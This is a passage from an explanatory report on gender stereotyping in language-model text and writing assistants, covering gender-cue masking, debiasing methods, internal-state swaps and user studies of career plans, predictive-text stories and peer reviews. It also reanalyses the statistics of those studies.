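An editor could try to hide the candidate's gender instead of balancing the descriptions. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency, a training post for doctors. They replaced names with placeholders and changed every male term to its female equivalent, so "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". Then they trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender from the edited letters.

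One of these models, DistilBERT, was right 99.9 percent of the time with the pronouns left in and 63.3 percent of the time with them changed. Alexander and colleagues call the second figure well above chance, but 69 percent of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would have been right more often. A fairer measure is the average of the share of women and the share of men identified correctly, because any model that guesses without using the letter would score 50 percent. DistilBERT scored 57.3 percent. With about 900 test letters, that is roughly four standard errors above 50, so the changed letters still contain weak evidence of gender.

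The researchers next looked for the words that indicated gender. "Humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" were associated with women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" with men. These words don't divide neatly into communion and agency. The evidence on "leadership" is mixed. Masking it changed DistilBERT's prediction from male to female more often than the reverse, which suggests that the model associated the word with men, but in a direct comparison of words it was slightly more distinctive of the women's letters.

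Alexander and colleagues then masked the most revealing nouns, verbs and adjectives and trained the models again.

| Letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male terms changed to female | 57.3% | 55% | 56.3% |
| Words chosen from the models' guesses also masked | 56% | 57% | 50.0% |
| Words chosen by direct comparison also masked | 57% | 54% | 49.7% |

*Average of the shares of women and men identified correctly.*

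Masking made hardly any difference for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Llama 2 fell to chance, but its overall accuracy rose to 69 percent, which suggests that it had begun to guess "male" nearly every time. The other two models could still detect some signs of gender, so Llama 2's result reflects its training more than the letters.

The masking also left gaps in the sentences, so the letters were suitable only for a machine to read. Alexander and colleagues raise the more serious objection that hiding every sign of gender also hides good qualities and important experiences. For example, masking would remove an applicant's service as an army medic because it hints at their gender.

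Hiding gender is a stricter goal than closing the agency gap. If nothing in the letters distinguished men from women, the agency scores for the two groups would also match. But letters with equal agency scores can still reveal gender in other ways, such as by mentioning combat.

When a model writes the letter, a developer can hide gender before the model starts writing by replacing the name and pronouns in the request with placeholders. A program would put the real ones back afterwards. If nothing else in the request hinted at gender, the model would have no basis for treating Daniel and Maria differently, and the expected agency gap would be zero. But real notes about a person often contain hints, as the residency letters show, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap would remain.

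### Constrained decoding and training

Developers with access to the model can intervene before the text is generated. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on the small task of completing a sentence such as "The engineer was" in 8 to 15 words. A sentence passed if it had at least one of ten agentic words, such as "confident", and at least one of ten communal words, such as "caring". The comparison covered 20 occupations and more than 72,000 sentences.

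Constrained decoding enforces a rule as the model chooses each word. A small program tracks whether an agentic word and a communal word have appeared, and the sentence can't end until both have. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples, in this case 750 sentences that had both kinds of word. Preference training uses pairs of sentences to teach the model to favour balanced sentences over unbalanced ones. Mahesh used direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training.

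The last method tries to erase gender from the model's internal activity. It trains a classifier to tell words like "he" and "king" from words like "she" and "queen", using the lists of numbers with which the model represents them. If *w* is the direction that best separates the two groups, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each list *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x*)*w*

This removes the part of *x* that lies along *w*. The method repeats the process until a new classifier performs little better than chance.

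| Method | Model | Sentences with both kinds of word | Different word pairs, out of 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | GPT-4o and two Llama models | 0% | 0 | 65 to 111 |
| Constrained decoding | GPT-2 Large | 100% | 13 | 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.9% | 100 | 68 |
| Preference training | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 24 | 77 |
| Erasing gender | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 4 | 34 |

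Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. GPT-2 did the scoring here, which favors constrained decoding because GPT-2 also wrote those sentences. Their lack of variety is a clearer drawback. Mahesh measured variety with entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is word *i*'s share of all uses of the words in its list. Ten equally common words give 3.32 bits. The agentic words under constrained decoding gave 0.48 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.4 words, and phrases like "confident and caring" recurred across occupations.

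The plain prompts didn't include an instruction to use both kinds of word, so their zero result doesn't show that prompting fails. GPT-4o would very probably have used both if instructed to. The study therefore can't show whether training works better than a good instruction. It also can't show any effect on the agency gap, because the prompts don't mention gender.

Fine-tuning succeeded on a narrow task. A program built the 750 training sentences from 18 templates, such as "Known for being [agentic] yet [communal], the [occupation] excelled", and filled them with the same 20 words that Mahesh later used for scoring. The model did also combine agentic and communal words for five occupations that were not in its training sentences. It is unknown whether similar training would balance a whole reference letter, where agency appears more through actions than adjectives.

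Mahesh goes too far in concluding that, because preference training only ranks one sentence above another, it cannot teach a model to combine two qualities. A strong enough preference could make balanced sentences common. But preference training rewards a model for making the balanced sentence more likely *relative to* the unbalanced one, and a model can do that while both remain rare. This fits the results, since 66 percent of the sentences had no words for either quality. The model may also have changed too little, because the preference run used a learning rate a quarter as large as the fine-tuning run's.

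With gender erased, about 95 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's sentences had no agentic or communal word, which Mahesh attributes to overcorrection. But between 80 and 87 percent of the sentences that the other three models wrote from plain prompts had none either. Mahesh did not run Llama 3.1 8B without any intervention, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Training can also damage unrelated abilities. *DR.GAP* (2025) reports that direct preference optimization slightly lowered a model's gender bias on several short tests. For example, the accuracy gap on WinoBias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, fell from 44.8 to 43.5. But the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell, from 65.1 to 61.7 percent, and the small reduction in bias wasn't worth that loss. A prompt doesn't carry the same risk, because a developer can delete it.

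### Swapping the model's internal states

If a model stored the child's gender in one place, a developer could perhaps change it there and leave everything else alone. *Once Upon a Bias* tested this idea on Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that wrote the paper's bedtime stories. The model processes text in 28 successive blocks, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. A simple classifier used the numbers for the prompt's last token to predict whether the story was for a son or a daughter. It was right 99.75 percent of the time after block 7, 99.87 percent after block 14 and 100 percent after block 21. This accuracy is unsurprising, since the prompt states the child's gender.

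To test whether those numbers affect the story, the researchers swapped them between matching requests. As the model read a request for a son's story, they replaced the last token's numbers with those from the matching request for a daughter, and vice versa. As a control, they made random changes of the same size, because any disturbance might alter the text. They used 96 combinations of country and narrator, with five stories for each condition.

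Without any swap, sons' stories had 4.8 more agentic words and 9.0 fewer communal words per 1,000 than daughters' stories. If the swapped numbers accounted for the whole difference, swapping them should have shifted the stories by about those amounts. None of the 12 comparisons between a swap and its random control was significant after correction for multiple tests. Taken individually, the confidence intervals rule out a swap effect larger than about half of the difference in agentic words or about a fifth of the difference in communal words.

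The model can probably still get the same information in other ways. Each token it writes depends on the whole prompt, which still contains the word for the child's gender after the swap. The researchers warn that other layers, other positions in the prompt or a combination of them could still matter, and that their result doesn't show that the model ignores gender.

Earlier layers may be a better place to look. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers swapped a model's internal activity between prompts phrased in ways associated with women and with men. Swaps in the earliest layers changed the model's next-word probabilities most, but this test concerned the style of the request, not the gender of a person in it. The researchers also shifted the model's activity towards one style as it wrote. A small shift towards the women's style produced coherent text with more hedging, while a large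 shift in the opposite direction made the model repeat "I", "We" and "Our".

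## Checking what people write with the assistant

People who use a writing assistant usually keep some of its sentences, reject others and add their own, so a gender gap in the model's own essays may grow or shrink in the final text. The natural comparison is the human baseline, text people write without an assistant, because writing without one is the usual alternative.

Hossain and colleagues first tested their two system prompts on Llama alone, then gave the two resulting assistants to students. Essays written with the biased assistant were clearly more stereotyped than those written with the neutral one. Essays written with the neutral assistant had a smaller agency gap than those written without AI, but chance could easily explain that difference.

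### Career plans by 123 students

The participants were undergraduates on the same course at an English-medium university, most of them in their final year. The researchers randomly assigned each student the male or female version of one of the four graduates' biographies, and one of three conditions: no AI, Llama with the neutral prompt, or Llama with the biased prompt. Each student wrote one career plan in a lab with no access to other AI tools. Those with an assistant had to send it between 3 and 15 prompts, and wrote the final text themselves. The researchers told the students only afterwards that they were interested in gender.

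The table shows the average agency scores and the stereotype congruence rate, which is the share of essays that recommend a job dominated by the graduate's own gender.

| Condition | Essays | Agency, men | Agency, women | Agency gap | Congruence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 (p = .045) | 0.450 |
| Neutral assistant | 41 | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 (p = .490) | 0.390 |
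| Biased assistant | 42 | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 (p < .001) | 0.714 |

The first row is a human baseline for the same task, which most studies of this subject lack. Students writing alone described men more agentically than women, even though the biographies matched. But the baseline comes from only 40 essays, and the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 0.013 to 0.227, so the true gap could be negligible or nearly as large as the one with the biased assistant. Hossain and colleagues also advise caution about this baseline.

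### What the biased assistant changed

As in Llama's own essays, the biased prompt mainly affected the portrayal of women. Their average agency score was lower with the biased assistant than with no AI (p = .037) or with the neutral assistant (p = .023), while men's scores did not differ significantly between conditions. About 70 percent of the women in the biased group's essays got a female-dominated job, compared with 15 percent in the neutral group's.

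Hossain and colleagues report that the agency gap was significantly larger with the biased assistant than in both other conditions. Their test covers all three conditions at once (p = .014), so it can't show which of them differ. The published averages and standard deviations allow a separate calculation for each pair. The gap was 0.210 larger with the biased assistant than with the neutral one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.34. It was 0.125 larger than with no AI, but the interval, from −0.02 to 0.27, includes zero. Similarly, the difference in congruence rates between the two assistants (p = .004) would still be significant after correcting for three comparisons, but the difference between the biased assistant and no AI (p = .024) would not.

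So the experiment gives strong evidence that the choice between these two assistants matters, but weaker evidence that the biased one made students' writing worse than it would have been without help. The fall in women's scores still makes the second conclusion likely.

The gap in the students' essays was 0.242, smaller than the 0.343 in essays that the biased model wrote alone, so the students seem to have reduced the model's stereotypes without removing them. The stereotypes may have entered the essays because students pasted the assistant's sentences or because they took its ideas and wrote their own, but the published results don't separate the two.

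*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, supports the second possibility. It describes writers shifting from generating ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. A student who would have opened with the graduate's circuit prototype, as the most striking thing in the biography, might instead start from the assistant's paragraph about peer counselling and improve it. Even if the student rewrote every sentence, the essay would still emphasise counselling. To find out how far this happens, a developer could compare each essay with the assistant's messages and score only the sentences that the student composed.

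### What the students noticed

In a survey after the task, none of the 42 students with the biased assistant or the 41 with the neutral one reported anything unusual about its suggestions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the biased group rated the AI's influence on their choice of career at 3.50 and the neutral group at 3.71. Hossain and colleagues conclude that students can unknowingly "internalize gender stereotypes" through such assistance.

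The question about unusual suggestions was optional and asked for a written answer, so a student who felt uneasy could have skipped it. Each student also saw only one graduate, without the matching plan that would have revealed the stereotype. So it is unsurprising that nobody reported a problem, and asking users to watch for bias would probably not help much.

The claim about internalizing stereotypes goes further than the data. The experiment measured essays, and a student can hand in a stereotyped plan without changing their beliefs about women. Experiments on other subjects have measured beliefs. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues found that an assistant that argued for one side changed what people thought about social media. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) found in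 two experiments with 2,582 people that writers' attitudes moved towards the position in a biased assistant's suggestions. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realize chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way. These studies make it plausible that an assistant could change beliefs about gender, but openly arguing for a policy is quite different from calling a graduate supportive.

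### Whether the neutral assistant reduced stereotyping

The neutral group had the smallest agency gap and the lowest congruence rate of the three. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may therefore reduce the stereotyping that people would show without it. If they are right, a university might want students to use a neutral assistant.

The relevant quantity is the difference between the two gaps, 0.117 − 0.032 = 0.085. Its standard error combines the spread of scores in all four groups of essays:

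standard error = √(0.122²/20 + 0.219²/20 + 0.125²/21 + 0.167²/20) ≈ 0.073

95% interval = 0.085 ± 1.96 × 0.073 ≈ −0.06 to 0.23

The interval includes zero, so the result could be due to chance. It also includes a reduction larger than the observed human gap. An appendix to the paper attributes the neutral group's non-significant gap to low statistical power "rather than absent bias", which fits poorly with the suggestion that the assistant reduced stereotyping. Low power doesn't show that bias was present either, and 41 essays are too few to settle the question.

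The congruence rates are even less informative. The rate is 0.450 without AI (18 of 40 essays) and 0.390 with the neutral assistant (16 of 41 essays; p = .656). Which rate is higher also depends on the threshold for counting a job as male-dominated or female-dominated. With a threshold of 55 percent instead of 60, the rate is 0.500 without AI and 0.512 with the neutral assistant. As with Llama's own essays, the low rate of 0.390 also hides a lean towards male-dominated jobs. Students with the neutral assistant recommended these jobs to 62 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women.

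If the agency gap did narrow, it was mostly because the essays about men scored lower. Their average was 0.074 lower than without AI, while the women's was only 0.012 higher. Llama's own style may be the reason. Its essays under the neutral prompt had similar scores for men and women, both below those of the students' unaided essays. Mixing in such text would lower the men's scores more because they started higher. That is an improvement if the goal is parity, but women's career plans would read much as they did before.

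Women also wrote far more of the essays in the neutral-assistant group than in the group without AI. The paper's analysis of male writers includes 34 of the 40 students without AI but only 24 of the 41 with the neutral assistant. (Its group sizes add up to 91 men, although the paper counts 89, so one or two of these figures must be wrong.) Among male writers alone, the gap was 0.127 without AI and 0.083 with the neutral assistant. That is an apparent reduction of 0.044, compared with 0.085 among all writers. The men's essays about women also scored slightly lower with the assistant (0.596) than without it (0.612). With so few essays, these changes could be noise too, but they give another reason to doubt that the assistant caused the whole difference.

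How large would a conclusive experiment have to be? For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between gaps at the usual 5 percent level, the number of essays in each cell, meaning one gender in one condition, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.122² + 0.219² + 0.125² + 0.167²) / 0.085² ≈ 115

That makes about 460 essays for the two conditions, compared with the 81 that the researchers had. If the true reduction was 0.085, their experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. For the congruence rate, the same reasoning gives

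*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

essays in each condition. Hossain and colleagues calculate that about 63 essays per gender per condition would reliably detect a medium-sized gap, but that figure is for finding a gap within one condition. Comparing two gaps takes more, since both are uncertain.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are correct only if the true reduction is as large as the observed one. If it is half as large, the sample has to be four times as big.

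The study has other limits that a larger sample would not fix. The students came from one university, 72 percent of them were men, and they used one model to write about four invented graduates. The job labels come from American statistics because the country where the study took place publishes no comparable figures. Like the test of Llama alone, the experiment had no plain default.

### Word suggestions that contradict the stereotype

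An assistant that pushes against the stereotype should have a larger effect than a neutral one. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) tested this with predictive text, the row of suggested words above a phone's keyboard. They analysed 2,865 short stories by 414 people recruited online. Each person continued seven openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Seventy-four participants wrote without suggestions, and the other 340 saw up to three possible next words at a time from a small Llama 2 model.

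For each story, the researchers prompted the model either to follow a stereotype or to contradict it, for example by steering the doctor story towards a man or a woman. A larger model then labelled the characters' gender in the finished stories, and its labels agreed well with those of ten graduate students (kappa of 0.78).

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
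|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.67 | 34.33 | 2.38 |
| Detective's partner | 6.44 | 10.29 | 1.37 |
| Doctor | 6.33 | 7.56 | 1.23 |

*Male characters for every female one, leaving out characters with no stated gender.*

Suggesting a man made no significant difference. The ratio for presidents appears to more than double, but the figures imply only three female presidents in each of the two groups compared. Suggesting a woman had a large effect for all three characters, but men were still at least as common as women in every case. For doctors, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Two other openings, about weddings, gave similar results for same-sex couples. Suggesting same-sex couples made them more common, though the increase was reliable only for brides, and they still did not outnumber opposite-sex couples.

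Baumler and Daumé conclude that removing bias from a model is not enough, because people bring their own preferences to its suggestions. That is right if the goal is equal numbers of men and women, but their results still show substantially less stereotyping than in stories people wrote unaided. Among presidents with a stated gender, 6 percent were women in the unaided stories and 30 percent were women when the model suggested a woman. This is better evidence that an assistant can reduce people's stereotyping than the career-plan experiment provides, although it concerns which characters appear rather than how people describe them.

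The reduction came from an assistant that always suggested women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if the assistant suggested a male detective in half of the stories and a female one in the other half, 25.5 percent of the detectives would be women. That is about half of what parity would require, but nearly double the 13 percent in unaided stories. The estimate is a linear interpolation between always suggesting men and always suggesting women, since nobody wrote stories under the mixed setting. A real keyboard might also offer "he" and "she" side by side, which the researchers expect would weaken the effect.

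Participants were also more willing to change a character's gender than to give her an unexpected personality. When the assistant suggested a threatening female president, more participants wrote about a benevolent female president, as they did when it suggested a benevolent one. Hardly anybody wrote about a threatening female president.

The researchers measured agency in three openings that fixed the character's gender, using the classifier from the 2023 study of reference letters. In stories written with suggestions, Mr Brown the teacher was significantly more agentic than Mrs Brown, and Thomas was significantly more agentic than Rebecca at a town meeting. A third pair, of students, showed no significant difference. Baumler and Daumé say the model's bias may have carried over into the stories. For the teachers, however, the difference was larger without suggestions, at 0.57 standard deviations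 against 0.38, and it missed significance only because far fewer people wrote without them. The suggestions may therefore have added nothing to the difference people already produced on their own.

Inventing a story on request is an unusual kind of writing. Someone describing a real visit to the doctor knows whether the doctor was a woman, and a keyboard's suggestions won't change that. Single-word suggestions may also influence people less than the paragraphs a chatbot supplies.

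### Peer reviews with almost nothing to transfer

The third experiment found no effect. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) studied 231 students who reviewed business plans in German. A classroom group of 52 received advice on features such as sentence length. The other 179, recruited online, all reviewed the same plan. Of these, 40 wrote without help, and the rest received suggested sentences from GPT-2 (50 students), GPT-3 (44) or GPT-3.5 (45). The researchers had further trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 11,925 earlier student reviews.

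They scored the reviews with GenBit, which measures whether each word appears more often near male words or near female ones:

score of a word = log(probability near male words / probability near female words)

A positive score means the word leans towards men. The average was 0.065 without help, −0.099 with GPT-2, 0.115 with GPT-3 and −0.058 with GPT-3.5. None of the differences between these groups was significant. The suggestions themselves scored almost exactly zero. One test found that GPT-2's internal representations linked male names with careers and female names with family, but a related test on whole sentences found no such link.

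Wambsganss and colleagues interpret this as a model's bias not reaching its users, and they are optimistic about using such tools in classrooms. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. The business plan was about ski instruction, and the researchers concede that the task is poorly suited to measuring gender bias. People reviewing a business plan have little reason to describe any man or woman.

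Averaging the scores can also hide a stereotype. Suppose "lead" is twice as common near male words as near female ones, and "care" is twice as common near female words as near male ones. Their scores would be 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. The peer-review result is reassuring about reviews of this kind, but it can't show that an assistant with stereotyped suggestions would be harmless.

### Avoiding harm and lowering the human baseline

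The three results look contradictory, but a simple model fits them fairly well. Suppose that an assistant moves people a share *w* of the way from what they would have written to what it would have written. Then:

gap with assistant = *w* × assistant's own gap + (1 − *w*) × unaided gap

In the career plans, the gap in unaided writing was 0.117, and Llama's gaps were 0.343 with the biased prompt and 0.019 with the neutral one. If *w* is one half, the formula predicts gaps of 0.230 and 0.068 for students. The observed gaps were 0.242 and 0.032, both well within the margin of error. In the peer reviews, neither the suggestions nor the unaided writing had a measurable skew, so the formula predicts no effect for any value of *w*.

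For the detective stories, the share of women can replace the gap. If *w* is one third, suggestions of a woman should raise the share from 13 to 42 percent and suggestions of a man should lower it to 9 percent, which is what happened. The fit is looser for presidents and doctors. The calculation also suggests another explanation for why, as Baumler and Daumé emphasize, people accepted words making these characters male more readily than words making them female. A writer who already had a man in mind would accept "he" without being influenced by it, so high acceptance of stereotyped suggestions need not mean that people resist suggestions that go against the stereotype.

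If the model is roughly right, an assistant does no harm when it is no more stereotyped than its users, and when it is less stereotyped than they are, it reduces the stereotyping in what they write, though usually only partly. With *w* at one third, even an assistant that always suggested a woman could not make half of the detectives female.

The evidence for avoiding harm is the stronger of the two. A one-sided test on the career plans, at the 5 percent level, makes it unlikely that the neutral assistant widened the agency gap by more than about 0.035, although nobody set this margin in advance. For the congruence rate, the same test does not rule out a rise of up to 12 percentage points.

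A reduction is plausible but will be hard to demonstrate. With *w* at one half, the neutral assistant should have narrowed the students' gap by only 0.049, and detecting that would take about 350 essays per cell instead of 115. *w* also depends on the writer. In the story experiment, people with elementary English overrode the suggestions significantly less than any other group, so an assistant's stereotypes, or its lack of them, would probably show most in their writing.
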